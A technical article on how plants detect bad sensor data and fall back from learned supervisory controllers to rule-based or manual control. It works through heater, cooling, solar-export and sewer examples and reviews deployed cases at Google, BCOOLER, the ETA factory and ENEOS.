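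A frozen-value check flags a reading that has stopped changing, since real measurements are noisy. APMonitor's *APM.FRZE_CHK*, a manual page for an optimization and control package, describes a strict version that marks a measurement bad if it has not changed since the previous cycle. The check catches instruments that sometimes stick at one value, such as gas chromatographs, and programs that run faster than the instrument updates. According to the page, a steady signal from a sensor with coarse resolution can also look frozen.

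Suppose a healthy outlet reading, rounded to 0.1 °C, repeats with probability 0.4 at each one-minute sample. The strict rule would then reject 40% of good readings. Waiting for n identical readings in a row is safer. A run starts when a new value appears, with probability 0.6, and the next n − 1 readings must all repeat it, so the expected number of false alarms is

1,440 × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹ per day

With ten readings, one input gives a false alarm every four or five days (0.23 a day), and with twenty it gives one in about 115 years. A controller with 50 such inputs would have 11 false alarms a day with ten readings and one about every two years with twenty.

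The formula assumes that each repeat is independent of the last, which is too optimistic for a very steady process. Suppose the true temperature is in the middle of a 0.1 °C step, and noise puts 56% of readings on that step and 21% on each neighbouring one. Successive readings still match about 40% of the time, but runs of ten identical readings now occur about twice a day and runs of twenty about every five months. An engineer should therefore set the threshold from the longest runs in the sensor's own records. Twenty readings also take 19 minutes, and the heater can pass 360 °C less than five minutes after a fall in feed, so this check alone can't protect it from a frozen outlet thermometer.

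### When "uncertain" should count as good

The fourth check is on signal quality, the label sent with each measurement. OPC Foundation's *Condensed Status restricted to NE 107* gives one standard's rules for setting the label from an instrument's self-diagnosis. A failure or a function check makes the label "bad", operation outside the specification makes it "uncertain", and a maintenance request leaves it "good". The label covers only faults that the instrument can diagnose, so a thermometer that has slipped out of its pocket reports the wrong temperature with a "good" label.

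Inputs labeled "uncertain" are the difficult case. According to National Instruments, a block treats them as bad unless an engineer selects the option "Use Uncertain as Good". Another option, "Target to Manual if Bad IN", then puts the loop in manual. John Rezabek explains in Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) that this combination can put a loop in manual even when its reading is accurate. Early fieldbus instruments kept reading accurately beyond their configured scale, up to the physical limit of the sensor. Newer ones do too, but they label those readings uncertain. Because "Use Uncertain as Good" is off by default, the loop switches to manual whenever the reading leaves its scale. Rezabek describes a fired heater that nearly burned after its temperature loop switched to manual this way, and advises engineers who replace a 1999 device with a 2024 model to select "Use Uncertain as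 Good".

On the example heater, an over-range outlet reading could disable both the learned controller and the temperature controller that should replace it, so the two need different rules. The learned controller should shed, because its training data probably included few such temperatures. The temperature controller should accept the uncertain reading and cut the fuel, because a reading that high only has to be roughly right to justify doing so.

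### Filling a gap, dropping a variable or shedding

If every rejected reading caused a shed, the learned controller would seldom run. If each of 50 inputs wrongly fails a check once a month, the controller would shed needlessly 50 times a month, or three times if only three of those inputs can cause a shed.

The mildest response is to fill a short gap. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learned controller for cooling plants that was tested on two sites. It fills a gap with the last value found within a set period. Ali and colleagues fill a missing hotel sensor reading from that unit's own pattern at the same time of day, and never use filled values to update the pattern. Their forecaster learns from every cycle, so a bad reading would also be a bad training example, and they limit how far any one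 cycle can change the model's parameters.

How long a fill may last depends on how fast the variable can change. If the feed to the heater falls by 10%, a held outlet reading of 350 °C is wrong by 3 °C after one minute and by 5.5 °C after two. The heater can tolerate one missing reading, perhaps two, but a building controller can probably hold an outdoor temperature for an hour. The fill must not reset the age of the measurement, or the watchdog timer in the DCS will treat an old reading as new.

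A longer fault may call for dropping one variable. MPC makes this fairly easy, because an engineer can leave a product-quality measurement out of the cost function and let an operator look after it. *Switching off*, an article in the trade magazine The Chemical Engineer, recommends training operators at the panel to drop non-critical variables and to switch the controller off. A neural policy has a fixed set of inputs, so somebody has to substitute a value for the missing one, and the policy then treats the substitute as a measurement. Designers can avoid this by training the policy with inputs missing or by keeping a second policy that doesn't use that input.

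Bad data should end supervisory control only when it affects a critical input. An input counts as critical if a wrong value can take the plant past a limit before another measurement corrects the error. On the heater, the outlet temperature is critical because nothing else corrects it. Furnace oxygen is also critical if the learned controller is allowed to work close to the oxygen limit, even though the reading has no effect on control on most days. Fuel price is not critical. Feed rate lies in between, because a controller that loses it can still correct from the outlet temperature, but later. Engineers can check their list by replaying a month of records with one input at a time frozen or shifted and measuring how much the requested fuel changes.

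Before choosing a shed mode, engineers also need to know whether the base layer uses the same instrument as the supervisory controller. If the outlet thermometer has failed, the temperature controller can't use it either. Without a second thermometer, the flow controller has to hold the fuel flow in automatic while an operator takes over.

### Checks on the requests

Range and step checks also apply to setpoints. National Instruments notes that a supervisor writing directly to an output block in remote output mode bypasses the setpoint's absolute and rate limits, so a supervisor that moves valves directly needs separate checks.

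Fixed limits protect the heater poorly. To cover feed rates 20% either side of normal, they must allow fuel from 44% to 66%, and at the normal feed rate 66% takes the outlet to about 380 °C. A limit that follows the feed is much tighter:

55% × (feed rate / normal feed rate) ± 3 points

At the normal feed rate, this holds the outlet within about 8 °C of 350 °C whatever the learned controller outputs, but only while the feed meter works.

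The DCS can clip a request to the limit and continue. But if it clips every request for ten minutes, the limit is setting the fuel instead of the learned controller. Shedding after, say, five clipped requests in a row makes the fault visible to the operator. If the setpoint reaches the loop through another block, a bad quality label can trigger shedding. A GE manual describes a PID block that switches from cascade to automatic, using the user's setpoint, when its cascade setpoint turns bad. An engineer has to enable that option and permit automatic mode.

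### Inputs unlike the training data

All the input checks so far test one variable at a time. Every reading can pass even if the combination never appeared in the learned controller's training. A neural network still outputs a setpoint for such a combination, with nothing to indicate that the inputs were unfamiliar.

Novelty detection measures how far the inputs lie from the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, where

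d² = (x − m)ᵀ·S⁻¹·(x − m)

The vector x holds the current inputs, m holds their training averages, and S holds their variances and covariances. As an example, assume the heater's feed and fuel normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is 1.5. If the fuel is 1.5 above and the feed 1.5 below, d is 6.7, although each would pass its own range check. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) apply this distance to a compressed description of a particle accelerator's beam and use it to switch from a learned controller to one that needs no model.

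Ensemble disagreement uses several networks that differ in their random starting values and in the order of their training data. They tend to agree where the data were plentiful and diverge elsewhere. Luo and colleagues combine this with predicted constraint violations. BCOOLER considers up to about 100,000 possible actions every five minutes and keeps an action only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the ensemble's average prediction for the constrained quantity, σ is the spread of the predictions, u is the limit and α sets the caution. Take a heater limit of 360 °C and α = 2. If five networks predict peaks of 357, 358, 358, 358 and 359 °C, the left side is 359.3 and the action passes. If they predict 350, 354, 356, 361 and 364 °C, the average is a degree lower but the left side is 367, so the controller discards the action.

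When no action passes the checks, the base layer should take over. Luo and colleagues found that some empty action lists had an ordinary cause, constraints that contradicted one another. Accepting a bad action is more dangerous, because networks trained on the same faulty data can agree and all be wrong.

Forecast errors can also serve as a warning. Ali and colleagues' forecaster returns its last error with each new forecast as a measure of trust. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that forward predictions alone detected unfamiliar conditions sooner, and with better precision and recall, than contrasting forward and backward predictions of each step.

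### Detection rates and false alarms

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) used ensemble disagreement to hand control from a learned policy to a conventional optimizer in simulated power networks. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar days, an ensemble of 11 networks wrongly flagged 5.8% of ordinary days, or about 21 a year. A simple novelty detector did almost as well, at 5.9%. But unusual days are often harmless, and the ensemble was better at picking out those on which the policy performed worse. Its disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reward the policy lost, while the novelty detectors' scores had slightly negative correlations with it.

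That protection often took control away from the policy. With the threshold set to miss 10% of the critical calibration cases, the optimizer took over on 75.8% of the held-out test days and removed 94% of the excess constraint cost. Allowing 20% misses reduced these figures to 61.5% and 88%. Zhang had to calibrate each trained model separately because the scale of disagreement differed between models, so a controller that retrains every night may need a new threshold each time.

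Other published scores vary widely with the test. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reports an average sensitivity of 0.997 on simulated heating and cooling faults, but sensitivity doesn't count false alarms. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Its detector scored a faulty sample higher than a normal one about 77% of the time, averaged over 20 faults, three of which researchers widely regard as undetectable. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues ran 30 detectors on data from real pilot distillation plants. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

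Blakely's study is the most useful for a control room because it fixes the false-alarm rate at 0.1% of samples, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each family flagged at the second of four severity levels. The classical detectors are statistical methods, such as checking whether many sensors keep their usual relationships to one another.

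| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Induced loop instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No neural detector scored above 0.12 on the real plant. That plant was almost always steady, and Blakely thinks the ranking might reverse in one that spends much of its time starting up or changing products. The detectors' training data also included the test periods, which may have inflated the results.

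Three sheds a day would be too many for most plants, so a novelty alarm should not shed the learned controller by itself. The alarm could first limit the controller to small moves, then shed it only if the alarm persists or a request check also fails. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that false alarms either cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts.

### Why drift passes every simple check

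If the heater's outlet thermometer drifts low by 0.1 °C a day, it reads 6 °C low after 60 days. Its quality label stays good because the reading is well inside its range, the daily change is far smaller than the noise between two samples, the noise shows that the sensor is not frozen, and the instrument's electronics are sound. Feedback hides the error further, because whichever controller is in charge holds the reading at 350 °C while the true temperature climbs to 356 °C. The only sign is about 2 points more fuel than the feed rate calls for, which a fouled furnace would also cause.

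Detecting sensor drift requires a second measurement. When only one chiller was running, Luo and colleagues compared its outlet temperature with the temperature in the common pipe it fed, which should have been nearly equal. The two readings disagreed until a recalibration made the chiller's reading jump. A rate-of-change check could respond to such a jump by rejecting the sensor just as it becomes accurate. After recalibration, a learned controller that had adapted to the old error, as BCOOLER did to some extent, would be compensating for an error that no longer exists.

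Drift does not always matter. In Saad Saoud's simulated building, drift at eight times the nominal rate raised the share of ventilation decisions that differed from those of a controller with perfect information from 2.6% to 7.0%, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. At nominal drift, smoothing the readings with a three-sample median raised the share to 6.3% with no meaningful benefit. The simulated ventilation only switched between two levels, so the result doesn't carry over to a heater running 10 °C below a limit.

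Even on the heater, shedding would not correct the drift, because the temperature controller reads the same thermometer. It is better to calibrate the thermometer and, until then, keep the setpoint further from the limit. Shedding makes sense only when the drifting sensor feeds the learned controller and not the base layer.

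## Which setpoints should the plant use after the supervisory controller is gone?

Engineers must decide which loop takes over after a shed and what setpoint it uses. On the heater, the choice of loop matters more, and holding a temperature setpoint is much safer than holding a fuel setpoint. If the flow controller holds fuel at 55%, a 10% fall in feed leaves the outlet about 17 °C too hot, whereas a temperature controller that output tracking has kept ready limits the rise to about 4 °C and then removes it.

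### Six fallbacks on the heater

Suppose the learned controller had been using 57.2% fuel to hold the outlet at 356 °C, close to the 360 °C limit. The operator's previous setpoint was 350 °C, and engineers have stored 345 °C as a preset. In the four rows with a temperature setpoint, the temperature controller takes over without a bump and the DCS then applies the new value. In the last column, the feed falls by 10% after the outlet has settled.

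| Fallback | Fuel just after the change | Outlet at normal feed | Highest outlet after the feed falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last fuel setpoint | 57.2% | 356 °C | 373 °C |
| Use the measured outlet temperature as the setpoint | 57.2% | 356 °C | 360 °C |
| Jump to the preset | 35.2% | 345 °C | 349 °C |
| Ramp to the preset at 0.5 °C a minute | 57.2%, then falling slowly | 345 °C after about 22 minutes | 349 °C |
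| Restore the operator's earlier setpoint | 45.2% | 350 °C | 354 °C |
| Set fuel in proportion to feed | 55% | 350 °C | 353 °C |

Holding the last setpoint is safe if the process can tolerate it for as long as the supervisor is likely to be unavailable. However, the last setpoint may itself be wrong. If the shed followed a run of bad requests, the DCS should hold the setpoint from before they began, so it needs to store a short history of setpoints.

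Using the current measurement as the setpoint is safe when the plant is already at an operating point an operator would have chosen. Here it leaves so little margin that a single drop in feed takes the outlet to its limit. This method also requires a valid measurement. Rockwell Automation's PID block can use the last measurement as a fallback setpoint after a failed output, a failed setpoint or an interlock, but not after a failed measurement.

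Jumping to a preset makes sense when the supervisor's last setpoints were dangerous. The preset has to be acceptable in every condition the plant meets, and the process has to tolerate the step. The heater tolerates such a step badly. With a gain of 2% per degree, an 11 °C cut in the setpoint immediately reduces the fuel by 22 percentage points, although holding the new temperature takes only 4 points less. With the one-minute delay, the outlet temperature drops to about 338 °C before it recovers.

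Ramping to the same preset keeps the fuel within about 5 points of its starting value, but the outlet stays above 350 °C for the first 12 minutes, and a fall in feed at the start would still take it to 360 °C. On a fieldbus loop in automatic mode, the setpoint's rate limit can do the ramping, but it also slows the operator's setpoint changes. At 0.5 °C a minute, an urgent 20 °C reduction takes 40 minutes.

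The operator's earlier setpoint has the advantage that a person chose it and will recognise it, but it dates from the learned controller's last start. After three weeks of continuous service, the feedstock or product may have changed, so the DCS should store the date with the setpoint and discard the setpoint at the next change of product.

Setting fuel in proportion to feed works without an outlet thermometer and handles changes in feed well, but it corrects for nothing else. If the fuel gas loses 5% of its heating value, the outlet settles at 342.5 °C. The rule also fails if the feed meter fails.

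A good simple rule doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. Some solar plants have a limit on the power they may export, and a meter at the grid connection lets them generate extra power for their own use. If contact with that meter fails, the controller described in SMA's *Fallback behavior in the event of communication failure to the energy meter* caps the output of the inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, at the export limit. A site that may export 5 kW and uses 3 kW itself could normally generate 8 kW. Without the meter, it generates 5 kW and exports 2 kW. This wastes capacity, but the site can't exceed its export limit, whatever it consumes.

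### When the plant was close to several limits

An optimizer earns money by moving a plant toward its limits, often several at once. Suppose the learned controller also set the heater's air flow. If λ is the air supplied divided by the air needed to burn the fuel, the oxygen left in the flue gas is roughly

O₂ = 21·(λ − 1)/λ percent

The learned controller had settled on λ = 1.10, which leaves 1.9% oxygen, above the 1.5% minimum. After the plant falls back to base-layer control, the temperature loop holds 356 °C and the air loop holds its last flow, both within their limits.

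Then the feed arrives 5 °C colder. The temperature controller adds 3.2% more fuel to hold 356 °C, which lowers λ to 1.066 and the oxygen to 1.3%. Both loops are at their setpoints, but the furnace is below its oxygen minimum. The learned controller would have raised the air or, with the fan already at full speed, cut the feed. On a heater with the overrides Kern recommends, the fuel would drop automatically and the outlet would cool.

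Engineers therefore need to store fallback setpoints as a set, with enough margin for the disturbances that the supervisor used to correct for. If the feed could cool by 10 °C before an operator responds, the furnace should start from about 2.7% oxygen. That takes 4% more air than the learned controller was using, or 4% less feed if the fan is already at its limit.

The route to the new setpoints matters too. Suppose λ starts at 1.10 and the fallback cuts both fuel and air by 20%, with the air taking two minutes and the fuel ten. After two minutes the air is down 20% but the fuel only 4%, so λ is 0.92 and some of the fuel can't burn. If both setpoints instead cover the same fraction of their change at the same time, λ stays at 1.10. Moving them this way respects any limit that is linear in the setpoints, such as a minimum air-to-fuel ratio, because the straight path between two acceptable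 points never crosses it.

### When only one loop leaves

A fault often removes only one loop from the supervisor's control. If a sticking damper makes the operator take over the air flow, the learned controller keeps choosing fuel setpoints as if its air setpoints still had an effect. An MPC program can treat the lost loop as a measured disturbance and plan with the rest. Meseguer, Joseph-Duran and colleagues propose a fault-tolerant MPC for sewers in *Fault-Tolerant Model Predictive Control applied to Integrated Urban Drainage and Sanitation Systems*. A neural policy writes all its setpoints every cycle, and unless its training included cases with a loop missing, its setpoints for the remaining loops may be wrong.

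One workable rule is that two loops should leave learned control together if, with one held still, the supervisor's moves on the other could break a limit. Fuel and air meet this condition. Feed does too, since a higher feed makes the temperature controller add fuel. The DCS could instead let the learned controller keep the feed loop but accept only reductions in feed. A pump that fills a storage tank elsewhere in the plant can stay under learned control.

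Putting every loop in one group is simpler but makes shedding more frequent. Under the earlier estimate, which assumes independent message losses, a single loop sheds about once in two years and a group of ten about once in ten weeks.

Supervisors also depend on more than one outside link, and each link can have its own fallback. Beckhoff's *Behavior in the event of communication errors* describes a controller for power-generating plants with separate settings for its links to the grid operator, the company that sells the power, the generating units and the meters. For each link, the engineer chooses whether the controller uses a preset value or the last valid one if it fails. Losing the connection to the sales company therefore need not affect the grid operator's limit.

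### How long a held setpoint stays good

A setpoint that was right when the supervisor stopped can become wrong over several hours. For example, a learned controller might set an air handler's supply temperature to 18 °C on a cool morning and then stop. In a room at 24 °C, air at 18 °C removes only 60% as much heat as the same flow of air at 14 °C. By mid-afternoon, the building may need the extra cooling that 14 °C air would provide.

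A reversion timer handles this by ending the hold and moving to a preset or a schedule. The engineer can calculate its length from the condition that makes the setpoint stale. If 18 °C is good enough until it is 20 °C outdoors, and the morning starts at 15 °C and warms by 2 °C an hour at most, the hold is safe for

(20 − 15)/2 = 2.5 hours

It is better still to end the hold when the outdoor thermometer reads 20 °C and keep the timer as a backup in case the thermometer fails.

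Fieldbus output blocks, which move the valves, have a similar feature called fault state. According to National Instruments, a block that loses contact with its host waits for a set delay, then either keeps its present output or goes to a stored value. The engineer also chooses whether the block uses the stored value or the last one in memory after the device restarts, which is easy to overlook. Beckhoff's controller saves its last valid setpoint and restores it after a restart, so a plant that has been down overnight may start on the previous day's setpoint.

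Electric car chargers now offer similar settings to householders and installers. Home Assistant's *Set failsafe* describes a charging station that drops to a chosen current if the home-automation software sends no update within a timeout. A Bender charger has a fallback power and a minimum time in the fallback state. This dwell time limits switching when the connection repeatedly fails and recovers. The household meter in KOSTAL's *Smart Grid power limitation* displays the time since the last heartbeat, the fallback limit and how long that limit lasts, so the owner can tell why the equipment is using less power.

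### Default limits for rooftop solar

The best-documented large scheme is in Australia. Rooftop solar panels in a neighbourhood all export most at midday, and the local network has limited capacity, so network companies used to give each house a permanent export limit. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) reports a trial, run with the Victorian company AusNet, of a limit that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase (most houses have one phase). In South Australia, software estimates the spare capacity at more than 75,000 transformers every 15 minutes and sends the resulting limits to inverters over the customers' own internet connections. By 2025, 27,000 customers had approval (SA Power Networks, 2025).

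Household internet connections fail often, so the fallback is part of the design. DEIP's *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025), from a collaboration of Australian government agencies and energy industry bodies, sets out the rules for solar inverters, batteries and other equipment:

1. The utility sends a schedule of limits in advance, along with a default limit. Each site stores at least 24 scheduled limits per device.
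2. A site that loses contact carries on through its stored schedule to the end.
3. It then ramps to the default, or to the fixed limit in its connection agreement if the utility has set no default. The standard ramp is 16.67% of rated power a minute. A 10 kW system going from 10 kW to 1.5 kW takes about five minutes.
4. When contact returns, the site fetches the latest schedule and reports what it recorded during the outage.

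After a power cut, the site instead deletes its stored limits, starts from the default and requests new ones, because a schedule from before the cut may no longer suit the network.

DEIP rules out an immediate switch to the default because unreliable connections would then cause large power swings. A widespread outage is worse because thousands of sites reach the end of their schedules together. If all 27,000 South Australian customers had a 10 kW system exporting at full power, a drop to the 1.5 kW default would remove about 230 MW, or 15% of the state's average demand, in five minutes. The real drop would be smaller, but DEIP still advises utilities to taper the end of each schedule toward the default. Tapering over three hours would reduce the rate in this example to little more than 1 MW a minute. It also protects the network when clouds or demand differ from the forecast and the utility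 can't send a correction.

The 1.5 kW comes from SA Power Networks' model of its network, in which existing equipment could accept an average of 1.5 kW per customer if every limit were fixed. The company also notes that a low default gives customers a reason to keep a reliable connection. The value now depends on location. In its *Solar Flexible Exports*, the lower limit is zero for houses on single-wire rural lines and for a few others with little capacity.

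Stricter fallbacks apply to faults inside the house. Under a July 2025 technical standard from SA Power Networks, an inverter that loses its link to an external device needed for export control must keep its whole output, not just its exports, within the limit. The link must then be stable for 60 seconds before normal export control resumes. If the export control function itself fails, output goes to zero.

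### What the default costs

In the South Australian trial, sites could communicate for only 89.3% of daylight operating time, partly because some inverters had not yet started up in weak morning sun. The network needed to restrict sites far less often than they were out of contact. On average, they had a limit of 10 kW, or their full capacity, 99.4% of the time. The default was therefore probably unnecessary for most of the time that sites spent at it, although a site without contact cannot determine when that is the case.

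In the summer of early 2023, customers on flexible limits exported well over twice as much as they would have under the fixed 1.5 kW limit. If the missing tenth of daylight had been spread evenly across the day, and every site had run at the default during it, the fallback would have reduced exports by more than 5%.

The utility's own software can also trigger the fallback. One 23 December, a bad weather reading stopped the program that calculated the limits. It had issued limits only an hour ahead, so about an hour later every site without a manual override dropped to 1.5 kW, even though the sites' internet connections were working. AusNet issued 24 hourly limits once a day, so under the same rules a Victorian site could run for up to a day before reaching its default. SA Power Networks has since decided to lengthen its timeout from 30 minutes to four hours. That will avoid many needless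 reductions, but a limit sent at nine in the morning could still apply at one in the afternoon, when solar output is far higher, so the taper matters more.

Even a strict default is not safe in every emergency. When South Australia lost its power link to Victoria in November 2022, operators cut the export limit on flexible sites to zero on three days. A site out of contact could still have exported 1.5 kW. With 27,000 sites and a tenth unreachable, that would be about 4 MW, which a grid operator can probably absorb. With a 5 kW fallback, the total would be about 14 MW.

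The energy lost to a cautious fallback depends on how much time the plant spends in it. If the fallback is 10% less efficient than the learned controller, a plant that spends 1% of its time there loses 0.1%, and one that spends 40% loses 4%. A plant that rarely falls back can therefore use a crude safe value, such as the full cooling to which some data centres default, but one that often does needs a fallback that also saves energy. For the air handler, the local controller could supply air at 18 °C when the outdoor temperature is below 15 °C, at 14 °C when it is above 25 °C, and at a proportional value in between. This rule needs only an outdoor thermometer and would keep much of the saving during a long outage.

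### Sewers in a storm

Holding the last setpoint is a poor choice in a sewer, because a gate that keeps its dry-weather position through a storm can flood the streets above it. The supervisor is also most likely to lose contact during storms, when it is most useful. *Teamwork without talking* (Dantzer and Kerkez, 2025) points out that severe storms often cause flooding and communications failures together.

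Most sewers were built to run on local control, and it remains the usual fallback. Schneider Electric's *High availability control in water and wastewater* (2026) describes two traditional forms, one using a second controller with simplified logic and the other using hardwired relays with floats. A float switch starts a pump when water in a pit rises to one height and stops it at a lower one, without a network or software. The Government of Ontario's *Instrumentation and Control* guideline calls for manual backup on all automatic controls at sewage works. It also calls for local stations that can block remote operation, which prevents a supervisory controller that comes back online from starting a pump while somebody is working on it.

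Floats have the same weakness as the heater's separate loops. Each pump responds only to the level in its own pit, so it may pump into a main that is already full and move the overflow downstream.

Dantzer and Kerkez try to keep the valves coordinated without the network. The small computer at each valve holds an approximate model of the whole drainage system and uses its own measurements to estimate water levels elsewhere. In their case study, control stayed close to a central controller's even though the valves reported only once every seven days on average. But they studied only one drainage system, and the method depends on each valve's model staying roughly right for days without correction, so engineers would still want the float switch as a backup.

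## How do learned controllers now in service fall back?

Most learned controllers in service fall back on the rule-based control they replaced, as at Google's data centres, two commercial cooling plants and a German research factory. The exception is a distillation column in Japan, where the operators take over by hand because engineers had not previously managed to automate the job. None of the accounts of these four deployments gives a running count of fallbacks.

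### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that advised data-centre operators on cooling. The operators learned from it, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that replaced it, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a cloud program reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends its choice to the data centre.

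The program discards actions in which it has low confidence and tests the rest against safety constraints that the operators wrote. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the learned controller violates a safety constraint anyway, the system fails over automatically to a "neutral state", with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules.

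Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state. It could be the same ordinary rules or a set of cautious setpoints, which would become outdated in a long outage. They also list constant communication between the cloud and the site as a safeguard but don't give a timeout.

Energy used per unit of cooling improved by 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with the period before AI control. The designers confined the controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. This probably also made each fallback easier, since the plant was never far from its usual conditions.

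### BCOOLER

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER, a learned controller, on two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The building-controls company Trane modified each site's control system so that it could switch safely between BCOOLER and the existing rule-based program. The rule-based program ran by default. BCOOLER could send setpoints at any time, but the control system accepted them only after an operator had flipped a switch.

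BCOOLER could lose control in three ways:

- It violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance.
- It found no allowed action, because of a software bug or constraints that contradicted one another.
- Trane, Google or DeepMind switched it off because its recommendations made somebody uncomfortable.

After a manual shed, Trane had to flip the switch again. Luo and colleagues are less clear about whether the two automatic triggers also latched.

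The first trigger works only if its constraints are well chosen. BCOOLER had 24 constraints on measured values, and some were at times so tight that the rule-based program violated them too. Falling back when such a limit is violated can hand control to a program that also violates it. Engineers can find these limits beforehand by checking each proposed trigger against records of the base layer's operation.

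Sheds also helped the team find faults. The automatic data checks missed some bad measurements, which the engineers found only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing a shed.

Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating daily between BCOOLER and the rules for three months at each site, then comparing hours with similar weather and cooling load. BCOOLER saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so the savings might be larger at a plant with ordinary rules.

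The analysis leaves out the two hours after every handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. That is sensible for comparing two controllers in steady running, but the published savings therefore don't account for any savings lost during transfers. The effects of a handover could easily last two hours, because one constraint kept the chillers from switching on and off more often than that. If the two hours after each return to BCOOLER saved nothing, a plant that left BCOOLER and returned to it once a day would lose a twelfth of its savings. The discarded hours, from roughly 90 handovers at each site, would show whether the real loss is higher or lower.

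### The ETA factory

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller in the heating network of the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, two gas-fired combined heat and power (CHP) units, a storage tank, and a buffer tank between the heat producers and the consumers. Every three minutes, the controller turns each CHP unit off or gives it one of two temperature setpoints, and chooses whether the storage tank charges, discharges or does neither.

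These commands overwrite those of a rule-based supervisor in the plant's PLC. The lower-level loops, which run the pumps and valves and regulate temperature, keep working throughout. The rule-based supervisor takes over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C, or 40 to 85 °C when the factory needs heat only for the building. The policy resumes once the temperature is back in range, without the manual reset that Trane required.

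Lademann and colleagues describe no separate threshold for returning control to the policy. If the policy's choices had cooled the tank to 45 °C, it could regain control at just above 45 °C and cool the tank again. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor avoids this cycle by returning control only when the pole is well inside the safe region.

The researchers trained the policy in simulation and then ran it in the factory for three days.

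| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below the supply temperature target (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in simulation, but in the factory it cost slightly more than the rules and let the supply temperature fall three times as far short. The small differences in cost and emissions mean little because the tanks started at different temperatures in the real runs and the test lasted only three days, but these limitations are less likely to explain the supply shortfall.

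The fallback was not designed to catch this kind of failure. In production, the consumers need 70 °C water at the top of the buffer tank, but the rules take over only when the middle of the tank has cooled to 45 °C. A policy can therefore keep the supply several degrees too cold indefinitely without being replaced. The figures from real operation also include any periods when the rules were in control, and Lademann and colleagues don't report how many there were. If there were any, the policy alone would probably have done worse than 3.5 K.

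### A column that falls back on its operators

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber, and its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies one of the ingredients, butadiene, in a distillation column. Two valves have to keep the liquid level steady while the column uses as much waste heat as possible. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's DCS, the plant had failed to automate these valves with either the DCS or advanced control, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes.

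A learned controller now sets both valves. Yokogawa trained it on a simulator. For six months it only advised, and when operators accepted a recommendation, they typed it into the DCS. It then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product during this test. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% steam saving over manual control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a 2026 conference that the controller had by then run for more than four years without model-related problems.

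Operators can stop the controller at any time. In the case study, plant staff describe this as going back to "normal DCS operation", but for these two valves that must mean manual adjustment. Whenever the learned controller sheds control of this column, operators therefore have to take over the valves. The DCS alarms, the interlocks and the rule-based limits on the learned controller's outputs stay active, but none of them controls the level in the column.

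A deliberate stop is easy to handle because the operator who stops the controller knows that the valves need attention. If the learned controller's computer crashes, the valves will probably stay where they are. Operators used to correct them every 15 minutes, so the level could start to drift in about that time. Yokogawa (2022) mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but doesn't describe them.

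The record of no takeovers also depended on people. Operators phoned a plant staff member several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller kept running, as expected in a demonstration of continuous operation. The staff now say they are comfortable with it.

The plant can also fall back from a new model to an old one. Staff are developing a model to hold the level within about 2% of its target, compared with 5% now, and say they can go straight back to the present model if the new one fails. Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the plant has used one model throughout. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, while the case study describes a new version that started in April 2022.

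All this evidence comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the conference report. Sakura's phrase "model-related" also excludes fallbacks caused by instruments, networks or an operator's doubts.

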